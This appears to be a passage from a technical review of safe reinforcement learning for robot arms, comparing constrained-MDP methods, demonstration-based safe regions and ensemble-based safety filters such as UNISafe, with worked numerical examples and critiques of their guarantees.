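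*Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026) avoids some of this needless caution. Its off-road vehicle adapts its speed to uncertainty about its own motion, but the penalty is for hitting obstacles. The vehicle can therefore drive aggressively in an open field even when its predictions are uncertain, but it slows down between a tree and a ditch. A robot arm with a similar rule would not have to slow down in unfamiliar empty space.

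### From speed to force

*RoboPace* (2026) limits a robot arm's speed near expected contact, using a camera-based measure of distance and a learned prediction of the time until contact. For putting socks in a container, the contact speed limit was 0.04 metres per second. At that speed, the three-kilogram effective mass from the earlier impact example would produce a peak force of just under 10 newtons, a tenth of the force at 0.4 metres per second. The predictor outputs early, middle and late estimates of the contact time, but the controller uses only the middle one. Using the early estimate would make the arm slow down sooner when the prediction is uncertain.

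*Tactile Sensing-based Secure and Gentle Grasping of Unknown Objects* (2026) connects uncertainty to force itself. Its model predicts the contact force between a gripper and an object, and its planner treats the range

predicted force ± β × standard deviation

as a constraint when it adjusts the gripper's width. The standard deviation combines errors in the touch sensor with uncertainty about how the object will respond. If the predicted force is 20 newtons with a standard deviation of 9, a β of 2 gives an upper bound of 38 newtons, so a planner with a 30-newton limit would reject the action. This removes the need to infer danger from speed or position, but it requires a tactile sensor, which the arm on the incline does not have.

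In *Precision at Speed* (2026), an 11.5-ton excavator learned to trace paths in free space by training directly on the real machine. After 40 minutes, its average error was below one centimetre. The bucket made no contact, and the study leaves open how ensemble disagreement could guide exploration and risk-sensitive planning when it has to dig.

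## Can safety limits hold throughout learning?

Penalties and speed limits make harm less likely or less severe, but most of the methods so far do not set a limit on acceptable harm. Engineers can build such a limit into the learning problem. Several methods have stayed within their limits during learning, in simulation and on a small race car. Their proofs assume smooth dynamics and measured states, so they don't cover a robot that learns contact tasks from camera images.

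### A limit on expected cost

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), each action produces two numbers, a reward r for progress and a cost c for harm. The robot looks for the policy that maximises

expected value of r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T

while keeping

expected value of c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T ≤ d,

where T is the last step of the episode and d is the limit. On the incline, for example, the cost could be 1 for every step in which the contact force exceeds 100 newtons. A limit of 10 would then allow ten such steps per episode on average, or 0.8 seconds of hard contact.

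In a CMDP, no reward justifies exceeding the limit. Lancaster and colleagues instead subtracted a torque penalty from the reward when they used MoDem. With that approach, someone has to choose how much torque one unit of reward is worth, and a large enough reward can still justify a hard push.

Many algorithms for CMDPs meet the cost limit only at the end of training. Suppose the policies that a robot uses in five successive episodes have expected costs of 60, 35, 18, 11 and 9. The last one meets a limit of 10, but the first four could damage a real arm. Safe exploration requires every policy the robot runs to have an expected cost of at most 10. Even then, the cost of a single episode can exceed 10, because the limit applies to an average over random noise and starting positions.

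### Testing a policy on several models

The true dynamics are unknown, so the robot has to estimate a policy's cost with learned models. Suppose the limit is 10 and five models predict costs of 6, 7, 8, 7 and 14. The mean is 8.4, so the policy passes a test based on the mean. A pessimistic test requires every prediction to be within the limit, so the policy fails because one model predicts 14.

A penalty on disagreement could also reject this policy, but only if its weight were large enough. The standard deviation is 2.9, so adding half of it to the mean gives 9.8, which still passes. The pessimistic test needs no weight, but a single inaccurate model can make it reject a harmless policy, and adding models can only make it stricter.

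Five models may also all be wrong in the same direction. To guarantee safety, the test would have to cover every model consistent with the data, and there are infinitely many. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes this worst-case search as generally intractable. Its method, SBSRL, uses a finite number of random models instead.

### Sampled models and a tighter limit

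SBSRL draws M models at random from a Gaussian process, and each one predicts the next state for any state and action. If M is large enough, at least one model probably stays within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. It doesn't matter which one, because a policy must pass the test in all of them.

Even the closest model is slightly wrong, so Vignola and colleagues lower the limit from d to d − Δ, where

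Δ = ζ × √D × T² × C / s.

Here D is the number of state variables, T is the number of steps in an episode, C is the largest possible cost of one step, and s is the standard deviation of the noise. They prove that a policy's cost in the close model differs from its true cost by at most Δ. So if a policy's cost in that model is at most d − Δ, its true cost is at most d.

The margin can use up much of the limit. With four state variables, 50 steps, C = 1, s = 0.1 and ζ = 0.0001, Δ is 5, so a limit of 10 becomes 5. With 100 steps, Δ is 20, which exceeds the limit, so no policy can pass. A smaller ζ reduces the margin, but the method then needs more models to get one that is close enough.

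If each random model has a probability p of being close enough, the chance that all M miss is (1 − p)^M. To keep that chance below δ, the method needs

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − p).

The proof uses p = e^(−D(B²/2 + φ)), where B limits how far the true dynamics can be from the initial model and φ grows as ζ shrinks. With illustrative values of 1 for both B and φ and 5% for δ, a system with two state variables needs 59 models, one with seven needs about 109,000, and the 50 latent entries on the incline would need about 10³³. These are worst-case requirements, and Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer models were enough in practice.

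After each episode, the method updates the Gaussian process and clips every sampled model's predictions to the range that still fits the data. This usually brings the models closer together and allows more policies. In the earlier example, practice with gentler pushes might reduce the prediction from 14 to 9, and the policy would then satisfy a limit of 10.

The robot also has to try policies that provide useful data. Seyde and colleagues encouraged this by adding an uncertainty bonus to the score. SBSRL instead requires the total uncertainty that the robot expects to encounter during an episode to reach a minimum. It then picks the policy with the highest reward among those that meet both this minimum and the tightened cost limit. In this invented example, the tightened cost limit is 9 and the minimum uncertainty is 2.

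| Policy | Expected reward | Highest predicted cost | Total uncertainty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 14 | 6 | Unsafe |
| B | 9 | 7 | 1 | Too familiar |
| C | 8 | 8 | 3 | Chosen |
| D | 5 | 6 | 5 | Allowed, but lower reward |

If an uncertainty bonus of weight 2 replaced the minimum, D would score 15 and C 14, so the robot would choose D, which is much worse at the task. The minimum has no effect when the highest-reward safe policy is informative enough. Once no safe policy reaches the minimum, exploration ends and the robot uses the safe policy with the highest reward.

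### What the safety theorem requires

By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the policy in every episode has a true expected cost within the limit. One δ covers the chance that no sampled model is close enough, and the other covers the chance that the Gaussian process's error bounds fail. If δ is 5%, the guarantee holds throughout training with at least 90% probability.

The proof requires three assumptions. The noise must follow a bell curve of constant width. The difference between the initial model and the true dynamics must be smooth in the sense defined by the kernel, with a known bound. At least one policy must be safe, with some margin, under every model that is plausible before learning starts. Without such a policy, the robot could not safely collect its first data.

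An arm that pushes a block up a ramp would have trouble meeting the last two assumptions. Contact is too abrupt for the smoothness assumption. Ten successful demonstrations do not prove that a policy cloned from them, an obvious starting point, is safe under every plausible model. The theorem also assumes that the robot can measure its full state, which camera images do not provide.

A second theorem shows that exploration ends after a finite number of episodes with a policy that is nearly optimal among those the robot can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. If every route to a better policy passes through unsafe ones, the robot may never find it.

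### Tests on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a race car

Vignola and colleagues first tested SBSRL with Gaussian processes on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. The safety limits capped the pendulum's angular speed and the cart's distance from the centre. With 30 sampled models, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode of all five runs and achieved nearly optimal rewards. A version that applied the limit only to the mean model exceeded it in both tasks.

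Even these tests did not fully match the theorem. The main experiments drew a new random prediction at each step, whereas the proof requires each sampled model to stay fixed for the whole run. A separate comparison with fixed models also recorded no violations. But Vignola and colleagues chose 30 models to match an earlier method's computation, not to satisfy the bound, and their planner penalised predicted violations rather than excluding them.

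The race-car test was further from the theory, using a version of the method that the theorem does not cover. The remote-controlled car had to reach a goal behind tyres while receiving commands 60 times a second. A motion-capture system measured its position and movement, and the software combined five recent measurements and commands into 45 numbers to compensate for delays. A Gaussian process would have been too slow for so much data, so the software used an ensemble of five neural networks instead.

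Learning began with 25,000 recorded steps, about seven minutes of driving, from a safe but mediocre policy. The safety limit applied to the kinetic energy that the car lost in collisions, and it allowed light contact with the tyres. Over 75 episodes, SBSRL improved on the initial policy while its reported collision losses stayed within the limit. A version that used the ensemble's mean had higher losses, although it started from the same data. The results are averages over only three training runs, so they are limited evidence about rare violations.

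Ensemble size made little difference in a simulated cart-pole test. Five networks were enough to stay within the limit, and larger ensembles left a wider safety margin but earned slightly less reward.

### Enlarging the set of safe policies

A pessimistic test, like a penalty on disagreement, can stop a robot from collecting the data needed to show that a better policy is safe. *ActSafe* (As et al., 2024) addresses this by splitting learning into two phases. The robot first ignores the task reward and, among the policies that pass the pessimistic test, selects the one it is most uncertain about. After a fixed number of episodes, it maximises the reward under the same safety limit.

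ActSafe has a safety proof for Gaussian processes, under assumptions similar to SBSRL's. In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, it incurred no safety cost while exploring, whereas a version that planned with the mean model did. ActSafe's final reward was lower, which As and colleagues attribute to its pessimism. Exploration that ignores the task can also slow learning. In a pendulum test by Vignola and colleagues, SBSRL approached the best performance faster than ActSafe did with either three or five episodes of pure exploration.

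For camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of latent world models. They tested it in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks in which a robot must avoid hazards. Their method exceeded the limit far less than the earlier methods, but earned slightly less reward than the best of them.

However, ActSafe had a 200,000-step warm-up during which safety did not count. As and colleagues argue that a network with random starting weights cannot ensure safety without prior knowledge, and that a robot could collect this first data under supervision. At the incline's 12.5 decisions per second, the warm-up would take about 4.4 hours, more than twice as long as MoDem-V2's entire training on the real arm. A warm-up that long would also include the early episodes in which the original MoDem pressed too hard.

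CERL, an earlier method from the same group, also learned from images in Safety Gym and used uncertainty to make its policies cautious. It did not deliberately explore to enlarge the set of safe policies, and As and colleagues warn that a search without such exploration can settle on a suboptimal policy.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

A robot can also check its safety limit during an episode. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives the robot a conservative policy that it can switch to at any step. The method, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking the proposed action and then following the conservative policy. If the sum reaches the limit, the robot switches to the conservative policy.

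Suppose the limit is 10 and the robot has already accumulated a cost of 4. If the pessimistic estimate for the next action is 5, the total is 9 and the robot takes the action. If the estimate is 7, the total is 11 and the conservative policy acts instead. The method computes the estimate by adding a multiple of the model's uncertainty to the predicted cost of each step, so it doesn't have to search for the worst model.

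The learner trains in simulated episodes that end whenever the conservative policy would take over. The learner's reward at that point is a cautious estimate of what the conservative policy would earn from there, so it learns to avoid a takeover whenever it can safely earn more. The robot can therefore pursue reward while reducing uncertainty, without a separate exploration phase.

In a simulated cart-pole task with greyscale images, SOOPER stayed within its safety limit and performed nearly optimally. Its image encoder had already been trained on a version of the task with different dynamics. Wendl and colleagues also trained a real race car from motion-capture data, starting with a conservative policy from a simulator. Over five training runs, the car roughly doubled the initial policy's reward and stayed within the safety limit on average.

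The safety proof assumes that the conservative policy is safe under every plausible model. On the incline, withdrawing the gripper might work as a fallback, but only if the robot switches to it before the gripper jams. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (2024) describes a related method in which an ensemble and a planner correct risky actions. Its initial data come from a controller that is already safe.

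### Planning a way back

Demonstrations can define a safe region without a formal proof. *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2019) requires every plan to end near a state from which the robot has already completed the task. The robot may enter unfamiliar states during the plan if its models predict that it can return. Each success adds states to the safe region, so the robot can gradually move beyond the demonstrations.

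SAVED also tests each action sequence in several imagined runs, using an ensemble of five dynamics models. It discards a sequence if too many of the runs break a constraint. For example, with 20 runs and a 20% failure allowance, it rejects any sequence with more than four failures. This is less strict than SBSRL's test, which applies the limit to every sampled model.

Thananjeyan and colleagues used the method to speed up surgical knot-tying on a da Vinci research robot. One arm learned to wrap the thread while the other followed a fixed program. The learner received measured gripper positions and had to stay within one centimetre of 100 demonstrations. During about an hour of training, its success rate was above 75% and it occasionally violated the constraint. The finished policy then tied the knot in 20 of 20 trials, taking an average of 22 steps, compared with 34 in the demonstrations.

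SAVED measures how close a new state is to earlier successes by the distance between their measured values. This works poorly with images, because two pictures can differ in thousands of pixels even when the robot is in nearly the same position. *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore compresses each image into 32 latent numbers and trains a classifier to recognise states from successful attempts. A second classifier learns to recognise constraint violations from labelled examples.

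LS3 can relax its safe region during planning. If no candidate plan ends inside the region, the planner lowers the classifier's threshold by 20% and tries again. This keeps the robot from getting stuck, but it also permits less familiar plans when the planner cannot find a familiar one.

Wilcox and colleagues compared LS3 with a version that lacked the safe region and with Soft Actor-Critic, which also received demonstrations. The table gives average rates over all training episodes in two simulated tasks. A violation meant entering a forbidden zone in the reaching task or pushing a block off the table in the pushing task.

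| Method | Reaching: success | Reaching: violations | Pushing: success | Pushing: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LS3 | 87.0% | 10.2% | 64.8% | 10.7% |
| LS3 without the safe region | 73.6% | 24.7% | 36.6% | 12.2% |
| Soft Actor-Critic | 50.2% | 14.6% | 42.5% | 3.3% |

The safe region cut violations by more than half in the reaching task but had little effect on them in the pushing task, where it mainly improved success. In the pushing task, LS3 had three times as many violations as Soft Actor-Critic. Wilcox and colleagues explain that less successful learners spend less time near the danger. That may account for part of the difference, but LS3 still had about twice as many violations per success.

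LS3 learned to guide a cable to a target on a real da Vinci robot without letting the cable or the arm hit an obstacle. It became more efficient than its demonstrations and had fewer violations than two model-free methods, neither of which learned the task. LS3 worked from images in which software had already isolated the cable. Training used 420 demonstrations, far more than the ten for MoDem-V2, and 150 partly random attempts.

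These methods differ in how they use uncertainty and in how closely their tests resemble learning from images on a real arm.

| Method | Use of uncertainty | Tests with images | Tests on real machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBSRL, by Vignola and colleagues | Applies the limit to every sampled model | None | Race car with motion capture |
| ActSafe, by As and colleagues | Applies the limit to the worst plausible model and explores where uncertainty is high | Simulated navigation | None |
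| SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues | Adds uncertainty to the predicted cost | Simulated cart-pole | Race car with motion capture |
| SAVED, by Thananjeyan and colleagues | Limits the share of imagined runs that break a constraint | None | Surgical robot with measured positions |
| LS3, by Wilcox and colleagues | Limits the predicted chance of a violation | Three simulated tasks and a real robot | Surgical robot with images |

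Only LS3 learned from images on a physical robot, and it has no safety theorem. Its constraint covered whether the cable or arm touched an obstacle, not how hard. None of these experiments shows that a cost limit can keep contact force low while an arm learns to push from images.

### What an average can hide

A limit on expected cost can allow a severe blow if it happens rarely. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 99 out of 100 episodes and 900 in the other one. Its expected cost is 9, so it meets a limit of 10, even though that one episode could break the arm.

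If costs cannot be negative, the limit restricts how often this can happen. With a limit of d, the probability that an episode's cost is at least K is no more than d/K, which is about 1.1% for a limit of 10 and a cost of 900. But training involves many episodes, and at 1.1% per episode, the chance of at least one such blow in 75 episodes, the length of the SBSRL race-car test, is about 57%.

Stachowicz and Levine's racing system used the average over the worst outcomes, a measure that would catch this case. In the example, the worst 10% of episodes have an average cost of 90, well above the limit. A stricter alternative is to limit the harm at every step. Vignola et al. and Wendl et al. both leave guarantees of that kind for future work.

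SAVED and LS3 check individual states, so a plan cannot offset one dangerous moment with many safe ones. But they treat all violations as equally bad, and count a light touch the same as a violent collision unless the constraint distinguishes between them.

### Who labels the harm?

All of these methods need someone to define what counts as unsafe. The race car experiment used motion capture to estimate the energy lost in each collision. SAVED needs a rule that identifies acceptable states. In the cable task, LS3's software detected contact with the obstacle by colour. If a definition leaves out some kind of damage, a policy can cause that damage and still satisfy the limit.

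A model also needs examples of harm to learn to predict it. For LS3's simulated navigation task, Wilcox and colleagues deliberately recorded 50 attempts that ran into the obstacle. On the incline, the robot could safely record only gentle presses into the ramp, so the models would have to extrapolate from these to dangerous contact.

Labels based on colour or position are a poor measure of force, and a hardware fault occurs only after the arm has reached a limit. A wrist force sensor would give a reading at every step, including during gentle pushes that never trigger a fault. Engineers could use these readings to label the training data even if the finished policy used only camera images.

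## What if every member of the ensemble is wrong?

When every member of an ensemble makes the same mistake, the predictions agree and the robot gets no warning. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 produced this failure in safety systems that work from camera images. They also produced the opposite failure, in which a robot stalls because ordinary movements look unfamiliar. UNISafe, which was designed to address both problems, prevented most failures in one test on a real robot arm, but each problem still occurred under some conditions in later tests.

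### Why the members can share a mistake

Suppose someone replaces the block on the incline with one that looks identical but is three times as heavy. Every member learned from pushes of the light block, so they all predict that the new one will slide just as easily. Giving the members different initial network weights doesn't help, because the old data still lead them all to the same prediction, which is now wrong.

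*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tests a similar case with a simulated car. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on images from 1,500 drives, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. To protect the car, they used UNISafe, which Seo and colleagues built around an ensemble that predicts the next latent state. The ensemble's disagreement barely changed when the car entered the zone and stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

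A different filter failed in the same test. It compares a critic's safety estimate with a target calculated from the critic's next estimate. Both numbers depended on the same faulty world model, so they stayed consistent with each other as the car approached the obstacle.

A shared architecture can also cause networks to make the same mistakes. If they all smooth out the jump in force when a gripper meets a ramp, they will all underestimate the force just after contact, and their agreement will hide the error. As Singh (2026) explains in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, disagreement measures at most uncertainty about the networks' parameters, so it misses any flaw in their design.

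### How an unfamiliar scene comes to look familiar

An encoder can remove the evidence of danger before the ensemble receives it, as with the thin bar across the ramp. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes a large world model trained on video from 200 simulated tasks. When such a model reconstructs an unseen maze, it can put the player and the goal in the right places but show the walls of a maze from its training data. A planner would then look for a route through the wrong maze.

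The squared error of the reconstructed images was roughly 120 times as large on ten new tasks as on ten familiar ones. Hansen and Wang then collected 50 episodes of random actions per task. When they retrained only the part of the model that predicts what happens next, its predicted videos were still far less accurate than repeating the last frame. When they also retrained the encoder and decoder, the predictions were more accurate than the repeated frame. An ensemble on top of a frozen encoder could have the same problem, even with more data.

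Hansen and Wang argue that these errors come mainly from gaps in the training data, and they tested three warning signals. One repeats a prediction with different random noise and measures how much the results vary, much as an ensemble compares predictions from several networks. All three signals had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.80 with the prediction error on 9,000 held-out video clips. The clips came from the training tasks, so this does not show how well the signals work in a completely new scene.

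### Does the spread match the error?

A robot can use ensemble disagreement to identify the less reliable of two predictions and still misjudge the size of the error. Singh measured how well disagreement reflected both the ranking and the size of errors in a published ensemble of five models, which predicts a four-legged robot's motion from joint measurements instead of images. Its disagreement ranked errors well, with a correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, or two seconds.

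The spread was much too small. If errors follow a bell curve and the spread is right, 68% of them fall within one standard deviation. Singh found that 16% did after one step and 4.6% did over 100 steps. The spread would have to be 6.6 times as large after one step, and 31 times as large over 100 steps, to cover 68% of the errors.

A planner that compares plans mainly needs the ensemble's spread to rank them correctly by uncertainty. If the spread is too small by a constant factor, a larger weight on disagreement can make up for it. But enforcing a force limit requires a spread of the right size. Suppose an ensemble predicts a force of 20 newtons with a standard deviation of 2 newtons. Adding two standard deviations gives an upper bound of 24 newtons, which is within a 30-newton limit. If the spread is 6.6 times too small, the bound should be about 46 newtons, and the robot should reject the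 action.

Singh attributes part of the shortfall to how much the members share. They have 89% of their parameters in common. The software also feeds the ensemble's average prediction back to all five members at every step, so their differences cannot build up. Over 100 steps, letting each member continue from its own prediction raised the share of errors within one standard deviation from 4.6% to 33%.

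Singh trained models and tested them on unseen recordings, where three fully separate networks reached 48%, compared with 42% for five networks with shared parts. Independence may matter more than the number of members, though the separate networks also had more parameters in total. In a cart-pole test by Vignola and colleagues, ensemble size made little difference. Neither result shows how many members a robot needs to learn contact from images.

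Engineers can try to correct the spread by multiplying it by a factor fitted to recorded errors. For the published ensemble, using a separate factor for each prediction length brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to 68%. But over 100 steps, only 84% fell within two standard deviations, instead of 95%, because large errors were more common than a bell curve predicts. Results were mixed on recordings not used to train Singh's own models.

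*When Active Learning Fails* (2025) reports that calibrating a model on familiar data can make its uncertainty estimates worse for unfamiliar data, both in neural networks and in models built from decision trees. The study did not involve robots, but an exploring robot depends on its uncertainty estimates most in unfamiliar situations.

### How UNISafe treats uncertainty as a danger

A safety filter checks the actions that another policy proposes and replaces those that it predicts will lead to failure. Seo and colleagues use a simulated car to explain why such a filter needs a measure of uncertainty. The car must avoid a circle and a rectangle, but the training data contain no examples of it driving into the rectangle. In the world model's prediction of such a drive, the car "teleports" out of the rectangle to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction would let the car drive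 into the rectangle.

UNISafe starts with a world model trained on recorded images and actions. People or software label each step of the recordings as safe or failed. A classifier learns from these labels to assign each latent state a safety margin ℓ, which is positive for safe states and negative for failures.

For each latent state and proposed action, UNISafe measures the disagreement of its ensemble by the Jensen-Rényi divergence,

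u = H(average of the members' distributions) − average of H(each member's distribution),

where H = −log ∫p(x)² dx measures how spread out a distribution p is. If the members all predict the same distribution, averaging them changes nothing and u is zero, however wide that distribution is. If they predict separate outcomes, the combined distribution is much wider than any one of them, and u is large.

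The two pushes in the earlier table of predicted forces have the same total variance, 81, but the formula gives about 0.01 for the familiar push and 1.14 for the new one. Noise that the members agree about therefore has little effect on the measure.

UNISafe then counts a prediction as unfamiliar if its u is above a threshold ε. It sets ε by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses recordings held back from training. For a real-robot task based on the game Jenga, Seo and colleagues held back 30 recordings. For each recording, they calculated u at every step and found the value that 90% of the steps stayed below. They used the 28th smallest of these 30 values as the threshold.

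The filter also has to act before a failure becomes unavoidable, since a tower that has started to tip will fall whatever the arm does next. Reachability analysis identifies such states by calculating a safety value,

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)},

where z′ is the predicted next latent state and the maximum is over all possible actions. V is the lowest margin that the robot will encounter if it always takes the safest action.

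Suppose the current margin is 3. Pulling a block to the left leads to margins of 2, 1 and 2, while pulling it to the right leads to 4, 1 and −2. The lowest margin is 1 for the left pull and −2 for the right, so the left pull is safer and V is 1. If every available pull led to a negative margin, V would be negative even though the tower was still standing.

To include uncertainty, UNISafe replaces ℓ with

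min{ℓ, κ(ε − u)},

where κ is a positive constant. For example, if a predicted state has a margin of 2, u is 0.8, ε is 0.5 and κ is 10, the new margin is −3. The state counts as a failure although the classifier rated it safe. When the car's predicted path jumps out of the rectangle, this change can make the path count as unsafe, provided the ensemble's predictions disagree at the jump.

Seo and colleagues train V and a fallback policy entirely on the world model's predictions. On the robot, the task policy keeps control while its next action has low uncertainty and leads to a state with a high enough V. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over. If even the fallback action is too uncertain, the robot halts and a person has to help. Halting is sensible for an arm in free space, but a position-controlled arm that stops while pressing into a surface may keep applying force.

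Task reward cannot outweigh the filter's decision, as it can outweigh the penalty in MoDem-V2.

### Tests in simulation

Seo and colleagues first tested whether UNISafe could detect a danger that was absent from its training data. They trained it on 1,000 drives that never entered the forbidden area, then compared several measures of uncertainty.

| Measure of uncertainty | Unsafe states classified as safe | Drives that stayed safe |
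|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Rényi divergence | 4.9% | 96.7% |
| Variance of the members' means | 2.8% | 93.8% |
| Largest noise predicted by any member | 11.9% | 79.0% |
| How common the latent state and action are | 12.3% | 76.9% |
| How common the latent state is | 43.8% | 64.0% |

The last row fits the teleporting example, in which the predicted final state looks familiar. The threshold also had a large effect. When Seo and colleagues raised it by 0.3 for the Jensen-Rényi measure, the filter classified 56% of unsafe states as safe.

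The uncertainty check helped most when the data contained few failures. With data from 1,000 expert drives and 50 random ones, the car stayed safe in 82% of 181 difficult starts, compared with 63% for a filter that used only the labelled failures. With 500 or more random drives, both versions classified states equally well. A robot that has just begun to learn is closer to the case with 50 random drives.

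In a harder simulation, a Franka arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 3,000 recordings and tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions, using the same policy to propose actions each time. An attempt counted as unfinished if time ran out before the arm succeeded or failed.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
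|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Labelled failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe using the variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe using the largest predicted noise | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |

The version that used the variance of the means failed two percentage points less often than the Jensen-Rényi version, although Seo and colleagues describe the latter as having the lowest failure rate. That difference could easily be due to chance. Unfinished attempts differed more clearly, rising from 8% with the Jensen-Rényi version to 28% with the variance version. The members in the variance version output only single values, so the filter can treat ordinary variation in contact as a lack of data and keep interrupting practised movements.

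UNISafe also reduced failures when the blocks varied in size, weight and friction. The unfiltered policy failed in 52% of attempts, the filter with labelled failures in 49% and UNISafe in 22%. Varying the blocks made the task harder, but 22% is still a high failure rate for a safety system.

In another test, Seo and colleagues compared the filter with a penalty on disagreement. They trained a policy on recorded data and subtracted half of the Jensen-Rényi divergence from its predicted reward at each step. The policy failed in 63% of attempts on the standard block task. Adding UNISafe reduced the failure rate to 26%, but left 33% of attempts unfinished. The result suggests that a mild penalty during training is a poor substitute for a filter. It is weaker evidence about MoDem-V2, which uses a different penalty, stays near its demonstrations and learns from its own practice.

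### Jenga on a real arm

In the hardware test, a Franka Research 3 robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top without knocking the tower over. It used one camera beside the scene and one on its wrist. Seo and colleagues made 720 recordings to train the world model: 480 successful attempts, 90 failed attempts and 150 recordings of random motion without contact.

They then replayed the actions from 50 recordings that had ended in a collapse. With UNISafe, four of the 50 attempts failed (8%). With the filter that accounted only for labelled failures, 82% failed, even though they gave it a more cautious threshold. The 95% confidence interval for UNISafe's failure rate is wide, at about 3% to 19%, but the difference between the filters is far too large to be due to chance.

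The test measured how well each filter interrupts movements known to be dangerous, not how often UNISafe would block a good movement or how much it would slow a policy that responds to new images. The arrangement of blocks also stayed nearly the same throughout. In a separate demonstration, UNISafe kept working when the target block changed colour and halted when the images became very different from the training data. Seo and colleagues give examples of this behaviour but no detection rate.

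None of these experiments measured contact force. An arm can press hard on a Jenga tower without knocking it over, so the 8% failure rate is no evidence that UNISafe would have kept a gripper from grinding into the ramp. Singh's measurements do not include contact force either, so the size of an ensemble's force errors on an arm that learns from images remains unknown.

### When the filter misses an error or stalls the robot

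Cao and Bansal tested UNISafe on two further tasks. In one, a simulated Franka arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model by changing the time between its predictions or by giving it delayed images. Under these changes, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of the filters they tested, but many attempts remained unfinished because the filter repeatedly classified the arm's situation as unfamiliar and the arm stalled.

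The task was for a real Franka robot arm to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed both successful and failed throws. UNISafe prevented many failures when the arm jerked the dustpan suddenly, because the action was unusual. It did much worse when the camera images arrived ten frames late, or about two-thirds of a second. The old images still looked normal, so disagreement between the ensemble's members could stay low while their predictions were wrong.

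Changing the threshold cannot solve both problems. Disagreement was about the same inside the slippery zone as outside it, so no threshold could have separated safe driving from dangerous driving. A lower threshold would also have interrupted the arm even more often on the shelf task.

Cao and Bansal propose a filter that measures prediction error as the distance between the latent state the world model predicted and the one the encoder produces from the next image. The filter then searches for the lowest safety value within a radius of the following prediction. The radius grows after large errors, up to a fixed maximum, and shrinks after small ones. In the slippery zone, the error rose immediately and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

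On the real arm with delayed images, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as this one. This method takes about 40 milliseconds per decision, compared with 17 for UNISafe, but it would still fit within the 80 milliseconds between decisions on the incline. Its main weakness for contact is that it reacts to errors that have already happened. If the first sign of a wrong prediction is the gripper hitting the ramp, the warning comes too late to prevent that impact.

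### What the threshold guarantees

The conformal threshold's mathematical guarantee covers only false alarms, in which the filter mistakes a familiar movement for an unfamiliar one. For Jenga, it guarantees at least a 90% chance that a new recording of the same kind will have at least 90% of its steps below the threshold.

The guarantee does not limit how often the filter misses an unfamiliar danger. A threshold too high to ever trigger an alarm would also satisfy it. Seo and colleagues have no examples of unknown dangers, so they cannot calibrate against them directly. Only experiments can show whether the ensemble responds strongly enough to such dangers to cross the threshold.

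The 90% figure is also an average over possible sets of calibration recordings. With 30 recordings, the true figure for any one threshold has about a 90% chance of lying between 80% and 97%. More recordings would narrow this range, but recordings held back for calibration can't be used for training.

The calibration recordings must also come from the same source as the data that the filter will meet. The filter can break this assumption when it intervenes, because its fallback policy takes the robot through movements that the recordings may not contain. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the guarantee for their own method has the same problem. Seo and colleagues warn that the world model can also mispredict the result of a familiar movement.

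### Unlucky outcomes and new constraints

UNISafe considers the expected result of an action, so it can miss danger that comes from chance or hidden conditions. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may serve the egg properly or flip it, depending on how much oil is under the egg.

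The LUCID method searches for the worst outcome that is still plausible. The search covers alternatives close to the world model's predicted distribution and excludes latent states that look unlike the training data. Without this exclusion, it could find impossible disasters and make almost every action look unsafe. LUCID uses recorded data to set how far the alternatives may differ from the prediction. In a test with a real Franka arm, it reduced the safety filter's failure rate from 44% to 13%. A comparable method for the incline would have to account for the different forces that one movement could produce.

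UNISafe is also limited to one definition of failure, which it learns before the robot starts work. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user supply an image at run time to define what the robot should avoid. For a robot that sweeps objects across a table, the image might show objects in an area that should stay clear. The user can later choose a different area without retraining the filter.

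AnySafe takes an image of a situation to avoid and compares its latent state with the states that the world model predicts. A learned projection first adjusts the latent states so that similarity reflects the kind of failure the user cares about. Conformal prediction then sets how similar a state must be to count as a failure, using pairs of examples that people have labelled as similar. During training, any recorded image can serve as the forbidden one, so the filter learns to avoid many different situations.

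Agrawal and colleagues found that AnySafe, their adaptable filter, performed about as well as filters trained for a single constraint, both in a simulated driving task and on a real Franka arm. But an image is a poor way to specify a force limit, because the latent states of a light push and a hard one may be too similar for AnySafe to separate.

### Can the filter be used while the robot learns?

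Seo and colleagues train UNISafe on recorded data and leave it unchanged during the tests. A robot that learns by trial and error keeps changing its policy and usually its world model too. Each change to the encoder can alter the meaning of the latent states and so make the ensemble, the threshold and the safety value out of date. The robot would have to retrain them repeatedly, and its safety in the meantime would need separate tests.

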